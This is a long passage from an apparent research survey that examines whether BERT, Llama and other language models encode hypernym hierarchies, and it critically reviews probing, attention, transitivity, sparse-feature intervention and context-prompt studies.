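Aspillaga and colleagues scored each tree by the number of edits needed to turn it into WordNet's version, averaged over the two estimates. BERT's tree needed the fewest, 49, which is still a lot for 46 concepts. If moving a concept takes two edits, one to delete it and one to insert it elsewhere, about half of the concepts were in the wrong place. They say the models capture the main categories but not the finer relations. The comparison between models is uncertain because it rests on a single small tree. ELMo had the best score on pairs but needed more edits than BERT.

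The models did especially badly on the names of taxonomic groups, such as genera and families. BERT's average F-score on these names was 0.48 and GPT-2's was 0.30, compared with 0.69 for word2vec. After reading the sentences, Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the context caused the errors, because many of these names could be swapped for others and the definition would still make sense. BERT's use of context may have helped in the seen condition, but it can apparently also obscure which concept a word stands for.

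Aspillaga and colleagues also tried a linear method like Hewitt and Manning's, but it failed to recover WordNet's structure. They concluded that the semantic information in these models isn't arranged linearly. This seems to contradict Limisiewicz and Mareček, whose linear probe worked well. Differences between the tests may explain the conflicting results, because Limisiewicz and Mareček compared words within one sentence and allowed the same words in training and testing. Running their probe on Aspillaga and colleagues' split would show whether its success depends on familiar words.

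### Attention between the two words

A classifier can also use BERT's attention weights. In each layer, BERT updates every word's vector by mixing in information from the rest of the sentence, and components called attention heads set how much each word contributes. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, tested whether these weights differ when a sentence contains a true hypernym pair.

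They took true pairs from a collection of features that people associate with concepts, and made two sets of false pairs. One set replaced the hypernym with a word at a similar level of generality, such as "raven" with "person" instead of "animal". The other paired the hyponym with a co-hyponym, such as "raven" with "crow", to control for similarity. They put every pair into five sentence frames, including "I like ravens and other animals", which gave 3,425 sentences per set. (They left out sentences in which BERT split either word into pieces.)

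For each sentence, they recorded the attention weight between the two words in 12 heads in each of 12 layers, for a total of 144 numbers. They name the model as BERT-large, but that model has 24 layers, so they probably used BERT-base. A simple linear classifier then had to tell from these numbers which set a sentence came from:

| Sets compared | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75% | 33% |
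| True pairs and wrong categories | 88% | 50% |
| True pairs and co-hyponyms | 84% | 50% |
| Wrong categories and co-hyponyms | 85% | 50% |

The 84% result is the most useful one for judging the role of association. "Raven" and "crow" are at least as closely associated as "raven" and "animal", so the classifier must be using something besides general similarity. But "I like ravens and other crows" is also an odd sentence, and the attention weights may just reflect that. The weights were lower on average for the true pairs, and Regneri and colleagues suggest that high attention may indicate surprise.

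Regneri and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their classifier may have separated sensible sentences from absurd ones. They reply that it could also tell the two false sets apart, although the sentences in both are equally odd. This shows that oddness isn't the only difference, but the remaining difference need not be hypernymy. The false sets contain different words, and attention depends on the words. The researchers don't describe a split that keeps test words out of the training set or a control that uses only the second word. Without these, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from learning how BERT treats particular words such as "animal" and "person".

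### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe would show only that a classifier can work out a word's category from BERT's vectors, not that BERT itself uses this information. BERT's vector for "robin" probably reflects words such as "nest", "wings" and "sing", because these help BERT to predict nearby words. A classifier trained on many words labelled as birds could learn that this combination indicates a bird, even if BERT never uses it to fill a blank with "bird".

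Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that semantic information may emerge as a by-product of learning to predict words, and that models might not rely on it in language tasks. BERT's results fit this in one respect. The classifier in the seen condition classified 92.81% of pairs correctly, while BERT itself chose the right category for only 44.1% of nouns in plural prompts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier had two possible answers and BERT had nine. But they show that BERT's own answers may not reflect information that a trained classifier can extract.

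Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and observing the effect. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* took a step toward such a test with three causal language models. Its probe, tested on words that weren't in its training data, had to distinguish hypernymy from three other relations and from unrelated pairs. At the best layer, it recognized 54% of hypernym pairs in Pythia-70M, 56% in GPT-2 and 75% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 20% for random guessing.

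The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the features that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding the hypernymy features from Llama to unrelated pairs increased the share that the probe labelled as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Removing them from true hypernym pairs changed 35% of the probe's answers from right to wrong. In GPT-2, the same changes had effects of only 9 and 4 points. Adding or removing random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

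This shows that a small set of features can control the probe's answer, at least in Llama. But the researchers chose those features because the probe gave them large weights, so it isn't surprising that changing them affects the probe. They did not measure any effect on the words the models predict, and they explicitly make no claim about it.

The corresponding experiment on BERT would remove the hypernymy features from its vector for "robin" and then have it complete "A robin is a ___". If "bird" became much less probable while predictions about nests and singing stayed the same, BERT would be using those features to name the category. If "bird" stayed just as probable, the probe would have found information that BERT doesn't need for that prediction.

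## Direction and transitivity in word vectors

If a classifier has learned the relation "is a kind of" and classifies humanoids as automatons and automatons as artifacts, it should also classify humanoids as artifacts. In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) tested how often this happens with BERT-base's vectors.

### Three senses from one chain

To build each of their 1,665 triples, Lin and Ng picked a noun sense at random from the bottom of WordNet, followed its hypernyms to the top, and drew three senses, A, B and C, from that chain. Each triple gives the true pairs A-B, B-C and A-C. For a false pair, they drew one sense from each of two chains and kept the pair only if neither sense was above the other. They used BERT to compute the vector for each sense from a WordNet example sentence.

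Lin and Ng's probe is a nearest-neighbour classifier. It joins a pair's two vectors end to end, finds the training pair whose joined vector is closest, and copies that pair's label. They chose it because it has no weights to adjust, so its score should reflect BERT's vectors more than anything the classifier learns.

The probe classified 72.6% of the test pairs correctly. It accepted 65.2% of the true pairs, so it rejected 80% of the false ones. In the 666 test triples, it accepted 63.1% of the A-B pairs, 66.3% of the B-C pairs and 66.2% of the A-C pairs. When it accepted both A-B and B-C, it accepted A-C 82.4% of the time, whereas perfect transitivity would require 100%. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT "lacks the ability to make logically consistent predictions".

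The probe accepted A-C in 82.4% of the triples where it accepted both A-B and B-C, but it also accepted 66.2% of A-C pairs overall. If its answers on A-B and B-C were independent, it accepted both in about 42% of the triples and must have accepted A-C in about 55% of the others. It is therefore considerably more likely to accept A-C when it accepts the two shorter links, but it need not be chaining them. A-C shares its first vector with A-B and its second with B-C. If the probe accepts A-B because A looks like a typical hyponym, and B-C because C looks like a typical hypernym, it will tend to accept A-C for the same reasons, regardless of B.

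The choice of false pairs makes this strategy more successful. "Entity" is above every other noun in WordNet, so it can't appear in a false pair, and other very general words rarely do. Lin and Ng don't say that they kept the senses used in training out of the test. Only 17% of the senses in the upper half of their chains have example sentences, so the same few general senses probably appear in both training and test.

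Their false pairs also never include a true pair in reverse. The probe was never tested on "an artifact is a humanoid", for example, so a probe that accepted any two words from the same chain, in either order, would have scored 100% on every test. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about direction.

Lin and Ng counted only triples that are true in WordNet. A test can also check whether a model's answers agree with one another, even if they are false. For example, a model that classifies robins as vehicles and vehicles as furniture should also classify robins as furniture. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) applies such a test to a multilingual model fine-tuned to recognize relations between words, and reports that the model's answers weren't transitive in any of the languages tested.

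### Long links in the training data

In their 2026 study of how relations appear in the geometry of word vectors, Cao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Lin and Ng's training data contains indirect pairs such as A-C. The probe is therefore trained on examples of the property it is supposed to derive.

Suppose the training pairs include "trout" with "fish", "fish" with "animal", and "trout" with "animal". The probe can learn from the last pair that "animal" is a correct hypernym for a word like "trout", and accept "robin" with "animal" because "robin" is a similar word. It doesn't need to connect "robin" to "bird" or "bird" to "animal". Aspillaga and colleagues used different words for training and testing, but they also trained on indirect pairs such as "poodle" and "animal", so their classifier had learned from examples that distant pairs count as hypernym pairs.

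Leakage would also explain why distance made so little difference to Lin and Ng's probe. It accepted 65.8% of the true pairs one link apart and 65.6% of those four links apart. (It accepted 58.3% at six links, but there were only 40 such pairs.)

Training on direct pairs and testing on indirect ones removes the leak but makes the training data ambiguous, because direct pairs fit both "is a kind of" and "is one step below". The one-step relation isn't transitive. A probe that learned it would fit the training data perfectly and still reject the indirect pairs, even if the vectors contained all the information needed to accept them.

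WordNet's uneven steps make this problem smaller but harder to measure. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015) points out that "person" is one link below "organism", while "cat" is eight links below it. Some direct pairs therefore span large jumps in generality, and a probe can't succeed by learning one typical step size. Because of this unevenness, the paper argues that the full transitive relation is a better-defined prediction target than the direct links alone.

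### A probe that sees only direct pairs

Cao and colleagues took their nouns from SemCor, a collection of 352 articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. These labels let them include words with several senses, such as "orange", which Ravichander and colleagues had left out. After removing names, abbreviations and multiword terms, they had 68,228 noun occurrences covering 10,409 senses. These senses formed 3,571 direct hypernymy pairs. Because a sense can occur in many sentences, those pairs yielded 769,979 pairs of occurrences. The two words in a pair never came from the same sentence.

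Their probe assigns each word pair one of seven labels: hypernymy, hyponymy, the two directions of the part-whole relation, synonymy, antonymy and "unrelated". It scores each label with the bilinear function w1ᵀ M w2, using a separate weight matrix M for each, and picks the label with the highest score. The correct label is "hypernymy" when the second word names the broader kind, as in "robin" and "bird", and "hyponymy" when the first word does, as in "bird" and "robin".

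Cao and colleagues divided the data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so if "bird" is in the training set, neither "bird" nor "birds" can appear in the test set. They split the lemmas into four parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated the procedure ten times. The training data contained only direct pairs, and each pair of senses appeared in only one order, so the probe had no examples of how swapping the words affects the label.

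To measure what a probe can score from label proportions alone, they trained a second probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the first probe's. Their main results are therefore margins over this control, not accuracies. A margin of zero means the real vectors were no more useful than random ones, and a negative margin means they were less useful.

The direction score resembles Guerin and Chemla's reversed prompts in that it uses each pair in both orders, but it is a form of paired accuracy. A pair counts only if the probe answers correctly both times:

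| Answer for "robin", "bird" | Answer for "bird", "robin" | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Hyponymy | 1 |
| Hypernymy | Hypernymy | 0 |
| Hypernymy | Unrelated | 0 |
| Hyponymy | Hypernymy | 0 |

A probe that recognized the two words as related but ignored their order would give the same answer both times and score zero. The bilinear formula, however, can represent direction perfectly. If the hyponymy weights are the hypernymy weights with rows and columns swapped, then the hyponymy score for "bird" and "robin" exactly equals the hypernymy score for "robin" and "bird". But the probe has to learn this arrangement from separate pairs.

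### Small margins over the control

Cao and colleagues compared fastText with three language models. ModernBERT is a masked language model with 395 million parameters. LLaDA, a diffusion model, also learns to restore hidden words using the context on both sides, but has 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is a causal language model the same size as LLaDA. The results for hypernymy are below. The paper gives no raw scores for fastText.

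| Measure | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, margin over control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Predictability, raw | – | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Direction, margin over control | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Direction, raw | – | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Transitivity, margin over control | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Transitivity, raw | – | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

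Predictability is the F-score for the answer "hypernymy" on direct pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest margin on all three measures, but Cao and colleagues caution that they didn't match the models for size or training data. Size can't be the only factor, because LLaDA is about twenty times as large as ModernBERT and does worse throughout. The results for hyponymy are similar, with direction margins of 0.11, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.17.

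For Llama, the probe got both orders right for 25% of the hypernym pairs, which is its raw direction score. If the F-scores for hypernymy (0.49) and hyponymy (0.46) are close to the shares of pairs that the probe labelled correctly, two independent answers would both be right about 23% of the time. The same estimate gives 17% for ModernBERT, matching its actual score, and 16% for LLaDA, which scored 11%. So a correct answer on "robin" and "bird" seems to make a correct answer on "bird" and "robin" hardly any more likely. This rough estimate suggests that the probes learned to recognize hypernymy and hyponymy largely as two separate relations, rather than as one relation read in two directions.

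Raw transitivity looks much better than raw direction, but mostly because of how the test was designed. Cao and colleagues measured transitivity with an F-score on indirect pairs, half in the hypernymy order and half in the hyponymy order, with no unrelated pairs. Each of these two labels makes up about 28% of the data for direct relations. A probe that guessed labels in those proportions would get an F-score of about 0.36, and the random probes scored between 0.35 and 0.40. Llama's 0.55 is only slightly above the 0.50 that a probe would get by choosing at random between the two orders, though such a probe would have to be limited to those two labels.

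The test has no unrelated pairs, so it can't show whether a probe would wrongly accept "a robin is a vehicle". It measures whether a probe still detects the relation and its direction over longer distances, which is only part of transitivity.

The margins shrink as the words get further apart. Llama's margin stays above 0.10 for pairs two to six links apart, then falls below zero at nine. For hypernymy, fastText scores below its control beyond four links, and LLaDA falls below its control before five. A probe can have a negative margin without reversing the hierarchy, because if it labels distant pairs "unrelated", it will score worse than a probe that guesses "hypernymy" more than a quarter of the time.

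Cao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with sentences about gyms, buildings and objects. The sentences for "gym" and "building", which are one link apart, both describe physical places with things in them. The sentence for "object" is only about recognizing words, persons, animals or objects, so it gives few clues that a gym is an object. The researchers suggest that context can reveal a direct pair but not a distant one, which fits their finding that most of the models depend more on the word itself for distant pairs.

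The probes may instead have learned something closer to "one step below", since they were trained only on direct pairs. The gradual decline fits this explanation too. A researcher could test this by adding indirect pairs from one part of WordNet, such as animals, to the training data and testing on artifacts. The training would then show that long links count, but the probe would still have to find them among new words. If the scores for distant artifact pairs stayed low, missing information in the vectors would be a more convincing explanation.

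As it stands, the result is stronger evidence that a transitive hierarchy isn't easy to extract from BERT's vectors than that no such hierarchy exists there. It still weakens the earlier case for transitivity, because the probe does worse on long links when it isn't trained on any.

### Both words in the same sentence

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Andor Diera and Ansgar Scherp obtained much higher scores from the same Llama model. They put both words into one sentence, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the model's vectors for the whole sentence. With static embeddings, this average would be the same in either order. A causal model computes each word's vector from that word and the words before it, so the average can depend on the order.

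Besides training their main probe, which has five possible answers, they tested direction separately by swapping the words and inverting the label, so that a hypernymy pair becomes a hyponymy pair and the reverse. Each figure is from the best layer:

| Test | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy, five answers | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Hyponymy, five answers | 58% | 64% | 84% |
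| Hypernymy pairs, original order | 69% | 71% | 88% |
| The same pairs, swapped | 60% | 63% | 81% |
| Hyponymy pairs, original order | 67% | 74% | 89% |
| The same pairs, swapped | 43% | 45% | 65% |

(The direction test used only hypernymy, hyponymy and unrelated pairs, which probably explains why its scores in the original order are higher than those in the first two rows.)

These results are good evidence that Llama's vectors carry information about direction when both words are in the sentence. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer before and after the swap. If it got 88% right in the original order, it could get at most 12% right with the words swapped, but the actual probe got 81%. If both figures came from the same layer, it was right in both orders for at least 69% of the hypernymy pairs and 54% of the hyponymy pairs. These minimums are only indicative, because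 Diera and Scherp note that the best layers often differed. They are still far above the 25% in Cao and colleagues' test.

The gap probably exists because the two probes measure different things. When both words appear in the same sentence, Llama can relate them before the probe receives any vectors. Cao and colleagues' probe receives vectors from two unrelated sentences and must compute the relation itself. Diera and Scherp's results therefore show more about what Llama computes from a pair of words in context than about what its separate vectors for "robin" and "bird" contain. Diera and Scherp also used words without sense labels and could choose the best layer, while Cao and colleagues' main results use the last layer.

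Swapping the words lowers performance by 7 to 9 percentage points for hypernymy pairs and by 24 to 29 for hyponymy pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy over hyponymy, but their paper is inconsistent about which word order it calls hypernymy. Its table of examples lists "dog" followed by "animal" as hypernymy, while its description of the swap test calls "The word animal relates to dog" hypernymy. So it is unclear whether the smaller drop is for pairs that originally began with the specific word or the general one.

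The drops would be hard to interpret even if the labels were settled. Swapping the words in a hypernymy pair makes "hyponymy" the correct answer, and vice versa, so the 81% is the accuracy when the correct answer is "hyponymy" and the 65% is the accuracy when it is "hypernymy". A probe biased towards "hyponymy" would produce this difference even if the model had no preference for either direction. The scores with five answers are also higher for hyponymy. But the two kinds of pair score almost the same in the original order, so such a bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The words in the two sets of pairs may also differ in other ways.

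Diera and Scherp's experiments with sparse features offer some support for their reading. In Llama, removing the features most important to the probe changed 41% of its answers on hyponymy pairs from right to wrong, compared with 35% for hypernymy. The probe's margin between the right relation and its closest rival also fell much further for hyponymy, by 0.94 standard units compared with 0.18. They take this to mean that hypernymy is spread over more features, so removing a few does less damage. But these figures, too, describe the probe's answers rather than the words Llama predicts.

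Their probe's accuracy also depends on wording. When they replaced the training sentences with "A occurs with B", accuracy on Llama, averaged over layers and relations, fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer still reached 92%. The information seems to be available in at least one layer, but a probe trained on one wording often can't extract it from another.

### Hierarchies that a bilinear score could miss

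Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can't rule out relations stored in a non-linear form. It could also miss some quite simple arrangements, such as one that Kiho Park and colleagues proposed. In that arrangement, the vector for a specific concept is its hypernym's vector plus a new part at right angles to it (described in Nava and Wyart, 2026, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*).

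Suppose "animal" is a vector of length 1, "bird" adds a second part of length 1, and "robin" and "sparrow" each add a third part of their own. The product w · v then counts the parts that two words share, and the squared length of v counts all the parts of v:

| w | v | w · v | Squared length of v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | animal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| robin | bird | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| robin | sparrow | 2 | 3 | −1 |
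| bird | robin | 2 | 3 | −1 |

For two different words, the difference is zero only when v is a hypernym of w, because w then contains every part of v. This rule has the right direction and works at any distance. But w · v alone can't distinguish "bird" from the co-hyponym "sparrow", since both score 2. A bilinear score only multiplies entries of w by entries of v, so it has no term for the squared length of v. The probe might learn a substitute from its training words, but it may not work for new words.

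The same limitation applies to a hierarchy represented as distances, such as the one Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for in BERT. The squared distance between two vectors includes the squared length of each, which a bilinear score leaves out. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also used linear probes for depth and distance. It found a few dimensions that mattered causally when models worked through artificial trees, and a similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning.

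Finding one of these arrangements in a model would not by itself show that the model uses a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart found a layout in word2vec and Gemma 2B that separates broad categories first and finer ones later. They argue that this layout can arise simply because words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text.

A probe can also have transitivity built in. Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, trained one on embeddings made for searching documents. It converts each vector into 128 non-negative numbers and treats one concept as a hypernym of another if none of its numbers is larger than the other's:

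animal ≤ bird and bird ≤ robin, therefore animal ≤ robin

The conclusion holds automatically for each of the 128 numbers, so the probe's predictions are transitive even if it never trains on indirect pairs. Their transitivity is therefore not evidence about the original embeddings. How well the resulting hierarchy matches the real one depends heavily on the measure. On 8,033 Wikipedia concepts, Kim and Joe report a score of 0.885 for the overall shape of the hierarchy but an F-score of only 0.111 for exact links, even though the probe had trained on 80% of those links.

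Before training any probe, Kim and Joe also used the raw embeddings to guess which of two concepts was more general. The guess was right for 69.1% of direct pairs and 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. Direction was easier to guess for pairs further apart, the opposite of the trend Cao and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because Kim and Joe used pairs already known to be related, while Cao and colleagues' probe also had to recognize the relation. It is easier to tell that "animal" is more general than "robin" than to tell that "bird" is, but "animal" is also more general than "hammer", which is not a kind of animal. A model could therefore carry a good deal of information about direction just by representing how general each word is.

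Another possibility is that models store different parts of the hierarchy differently. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned a separate linear transformation for each subject area and each level of a hierarchy. They tested the transformations on branches left out of training, using only facts the model already answered correctly. For organisms, the transformations identified the right parent in Llama 3.1 8B 72% of the time.

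Unlike Diera and Scherp, they then measured how changing a word's vectors affected the model's own predictions. They subtracted the direction for the word's category from Llama's internal vectors and added the direction for another category. For example, this made Llama predict "soccer player" instead of "baseball player" for Hank Aaron, but a similar change did not make it predict "tennis player" for LeBron James. For organisms, 57% of the changes made the new category more probable than the original.

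A transformation learned in one subject area often identified parents in another, but it was much worse at changing the model's predictions there. A single table of weights for all nouns, like the one in Cao and colleagues' probe, might therefore pick up the information that subject areas share and miss the features the model uses within each area.

These results don't establish transitivity, because each level has its own transformation and the levels can disagree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. The results also don't hold equally for every model. On a set of organisms that four models all answered correctly, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of the changes had the intended effect on the model's predictions. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind those predictions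 may not be linear.

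## Word senses and sentence context

Many nouns, such as "orange", belong to different categories in different sentences. Ravichander and colleagues left such nouns out of their 576 prompts, so ambiguity can't explain BERT's failures on those prompts. Other tests are needed to show whether BERT picks the category that fits a noun's meaning in a given sentence.

### A category word in place of the noun

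Ravichander and colleagues did run a test of context. They found 186 Wikipedia sentences containing one of their nouns and put a blank where the noun had been, so that "A robin perches in its nest" became "A ___ perches in its nest". BERT was right if it gave "bird" the highest probability among the nine category words. The sentences couldn't contain the category word already, and they had to meet three other requirements:

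| Requirement | A sentence that fails | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The category word must make sense in the sentence | "The New York Public Library fired John" | A building can't fire anyone |
| The sentence must rule out the other categories | "The charity began preservation efforts to save the robin" | A charity could also save an insect |
| The sentence must stay true with the category word in it | "The largest salmon caught in the lake was 150cm" | The largest fish may not have been a salmon |

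The first requirement excludes some of the most interesting cases, such as "library", which can mean a building or an institution. A sentence about a library firing staff uses the institution meaning. Such sentences could have shown whether BERT distinguishes the two meanings.

BERT chose the right category for 137 of the 186 sentences (73.66%), compared with 59 (31.72%) for always choosing the most common category. BERT scored lower on the singular prompts (67.53%). The 73.66% may be slightly too low, because one of the sentences has "an awl" where BERT should answer "tool". If "an" stayed in front of the blank, it made BERT less likely to choose the right answer.

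But BERT never sees the word "robin" in this test. Under the second requirement, the rest of the sentence must be enough to identify the category, so a reader who had never heard of robins could answer "bird". A correct answer shows that BERT has learned what kind of thing perches in a nest and can use a general word where the original text had a specific one, but not that it has learned that robins are birds.

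BERT was right in the singular, the plural and the context test for only 62 of the 186 nouns (33.33%), while giving the same answer every time would get 59 right. The plural probably accounts for most of this low score. On the full set of 576 nouns, BERT was right in both singular and plural for 36.63%. At that rate, about 68 of the 186 would have passed the first two tests, and 62 of those also passed the third. This estimate is rough because the smaller set has a different mix of categories. Context made more difference with Fischler's 18 familiar nouns, where BERT got 14 right in both singular and plural but only nine in all three tests.

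### Adding a sentence before the prompt

Hanna and Mareček kept the noun visible and put a sentence in front of the prompt, as in "A rose smells nice. A rose is a ___". They expected this to make the prompts more like BERT's training text and to clarify what the noun meant. They wrote one sentence for each of their 25 categories. In another version, they took the sentences from SemCor, the collection of articles with sense labels. For each noun, they looked for the first WordNet sense under the expected category and used the first SemCor sentence with the noun in that sense.

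They also tried adding a second member of the category after the prompt, as in "A rose is a ___. So is a tulip." These are BERT-base's scores on their 863 everyday words, with x′ standing for the second word:

| Prompt | Category in the norms | Same, given word removed | Any listed hypernym, given word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x is a ___ | 30.3% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Handwritten sentence, then the prompt | 42.5% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
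| SemCor sentence, then the prompt | 29.7% | 33.6% | 40.3% |
| A x is a ___. So is a x′ (from the same category) | 51.7% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| A x is a ___. So is a x′ (chosen automatically) | 41.2% | 47.2% | 53.1% |

The handwritten sentences raise the strictest score by 12 percentage points, but the gain halves when BERT can't repeat the given word and falls below two points when other hypernyms also count. So the added sentence mostly makes BERT repeat the given word less often and use the category name in the norms. It seldom corrects an answer that was truly wrong.

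Even the remaining gain may come from clues to the category in the sentences. Hanna and Mareček tried to avoid such clues but acknowledge that some might remain. For example, "smells nice" suggests a flower whatever the noun is. One way to check would be to give BERT "A hammer smells nice. A hammer is a ___" and see whether "flower" becomes more probable.

The SemCor sentences use the noun in the right sense but weren't written to help BERT answer the question. Placing them before the prompt leaves the strictest score almost unchanged and lowers the other two by five or six points. Hanna and Mareček read the answers and found that BERT often gave words that could reasonably continue the text but weren't hypernyms. These answers don't mean that BERT misunderstood the noun, because a sentence from a news article followed by "A rose is a" is odd text, and the added sentence may suggest continuations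 unrelated to categories.

### "Orange" with "purple"

The second member of the category helps most. Hanna and Mareček explain this with the example "Orange is a ___. So is purple", where only "colour" fits both sentences.

A model that answers "colour" here may have recognized the right sense of "orange", but simple association would give the same answer. Suppose that a model stores one number for how strongly each word goes with each category, and adds the numbers for the words it sees:

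| Invented strength of association | fruit | colour |
|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| purple | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both words together | 0.7 | 1.2 |

This model outputs "fruit" for "orange" alone and "colour" when "purple" also appears. It has no separate senses of "orange", and its association score for "orange" and "fruit" never changes. A better test would use a sentence whose word associations favour the wrong sense, such as "The orange in the purple bowl was ripe". A model that interpreted this sentence correctly would still classify the orange as a fruit.

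The scores in the table don't measure whether a model uses the right sense of a word either. They cover all 863 words, and a second category member can help with an unambiguous word as much as with an ambiguous one. The most lenient score accepts a hypernym of any sense, so "fruit" would count as correct for "orange" even next to "purple". Hanna and Mareček also gave each noun the article it needed, if any, and the difference between "an orange" and "orange" is already a clue to the sense.

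Another weakness of the 51.7% result is that the researchers took the second word from the answer key. Someone who doesn't know what a kea is can still complete "A kea is a ___. So is a parrot." In the automatic version, they used the word with the most similar fastText vector, which requires no knowledge of the category. Accuracy fell to 41.2%, so about half of the improvement over the basic prompt remained.

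### Anchored prompts

In *Seeking Clozure*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023) had BERT-large itself find the second word, which they call an anchor. In their example, BERT answers "fish" for both "A kea is a ___" and "___ such as keas", but "birds" for "___ such as keas and parrots". The idea comes from earlier work on searching text for hypernyms, where it missed many pairs because all three words had to appear together. A language model doesn't have this problem because the researcher can put any three words into a prompt.

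The method has three steps:

1. BERT fills blanks such as "such as keas and ___" in a range of wordings. Each candidate anchor gets a score, which is its average probability over the wordings that had it among their ten most probable words.
2. The five candidates with the highest scores become anchors, and each one goes into its own copy of the main prompts.
3. BERT fills the category blank in every copy, and the method ranks the possible answers by their average log probability:

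score of "birds" = average over all prompts of log P("birds" | prompt)

Liu and colleagues used open-vocabulary scoring and counted an answer as correct if it was among the top ten. They tested two families of prompts, one built around "is a" (three wordings) and one around "such as" (six wordings). The results below are for the nouns from Ravichander and colleagues' test, one of their six datasets:

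| Prompts | Correct overall | Correct in both singular and plural | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a" family | 66.8% | 4.5% | 42.5% |
| "is a" family with anchors | 67.2% | 2.3% | 49.0% |
| "such as" family | 66.1% | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| "such as" family with anchors | 62.7% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Anchors improve consistency more than accuracy. On all six datasets, they raised the share of answers that were correct in every wording, for both "is a" and "such as" prompts. Overall accuracy rose on five datasets for "is a" prompts, but on only one for "such as" prompts.

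The 4.5% helps explain why BERT does so badly on plural prompts. Liu and colleagues found that unrestricted answers to such prompts tend to be verbs and adjectives, such as "grown", "eaten" and "orange" for carrots, which are sensible ways to finish the sentence. BERT gets far more nouns right in both singular and plural when the prompt uses "such as". "Cars are trees" is therefore weaker evidence of a mistaken belief about cars than it first appears.

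It's less clear what the anchors reveal about BERT's knowledge of keas. If "parrots" appears in every wording, BERT could give the same correct answer each time from "parrots" alone. Replacing "keas" with a made-up word would show how often this happens. BERT did produce the anchor after seeing "keas", so the answer still depends on something it learned about them. But that could be just an association between keas and parrots, combined with the more familiar fact that parrots are birds.

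The anchors also sometimes include the answer. For "terebinth", a kind of tree, BERT's top three answers without anchors were "stone", "sculpture" and "rock". With anchors, they were "tree", "plant" and "sculpture", but the five anchors included "tree" and "plant". Other anchors were irrelevant, such as "yes" and "actually" for "motel". On Ravichander and colleagues' nouns, the top anchor was a close relative of the noun in WordNet only 28.6% of the time.

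Anchors sometimes made the answers worse, and Liu and colleagues found that ambiguity was a common reason. For example, a fan can be a person or an appliance. If BERT picks an anchor that fits one sense and the answer key uses the other, the prompt leads to an answer that counts as wrong. BERT should use the anchor to interpret "fan", but the error comes from picking the anchor without a sentence to show which sense the question is about.

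### Tests built around word senses

A test of hypernymy between word senses needs to give each word its own context. *Detecting Asymmetric Semantic Relations in Context* (Vyas and Carpuat, 2017) introduced such a test set, called WHiC. The task is to decide whether one word is a hypernym of another as the two are used in particular contexts, which come from WordNet's example sentences. For instance, "fruit" is a hypernym of "orange" in "she peeled an orange" but not in "orange paint". A system that ignores the contexts gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

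Each item in *WiC-TSV* (2020) consists of a word in a single sentence and a description of one sense. The model predicts whether the word has that sense in the sentence. One version of the task describes the sense by its hypernyms, another by a definition, and a third by both. The model doesn't get a list of the word's other senses, so it can't answer by elimination. According to *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), about 85% of the items come from an older test called WiC, which is based on WordNet's senses.

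Both designs suit the question better than a prompt such as "An orange is a ___", because in both the correct answer for the same word depends on the sentence. However, a model could still use word associations to answer correctly. "Paint" goes with "colour", so it could reject "fruit" for "orange paint" by comparing the topic of the sentence with the proposed hypernym.

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, tested BERT's vectors on a much larger scale. They noted that other researchers had criticized WordNet's senses as too fine-grained, so they used 34 broad classes, such as "organization", "food" and "language". In their example, "Apple" belongs to "organization" in "Apple stock rises" and to "food" in "Apple juice is healthy". They trained a separate classifier for each class, using Wikipedia sentences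 with class labels, and tested it on about 44,000 other words.

The F-score was almost 0.85. This is good evidence that BERT's vectors often reflect the class a word has in a sentence, even if the classifier hasn't seen the word before. All the classes had appeared in training, as in the easier of Ravichander and colleagues' two conditions, so the result doesn't show that a classifier could handle a new class.

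The scoring is also lenient. Zhao and colleagues group the sentences by word and class, and give a group full credit if the classifier gets at least half of its sentences right. "Airheads", for example, is both a candy and a film. It appears as a film in 47 sentences, and the classifier gets full credit if it is right on only 24 of them.

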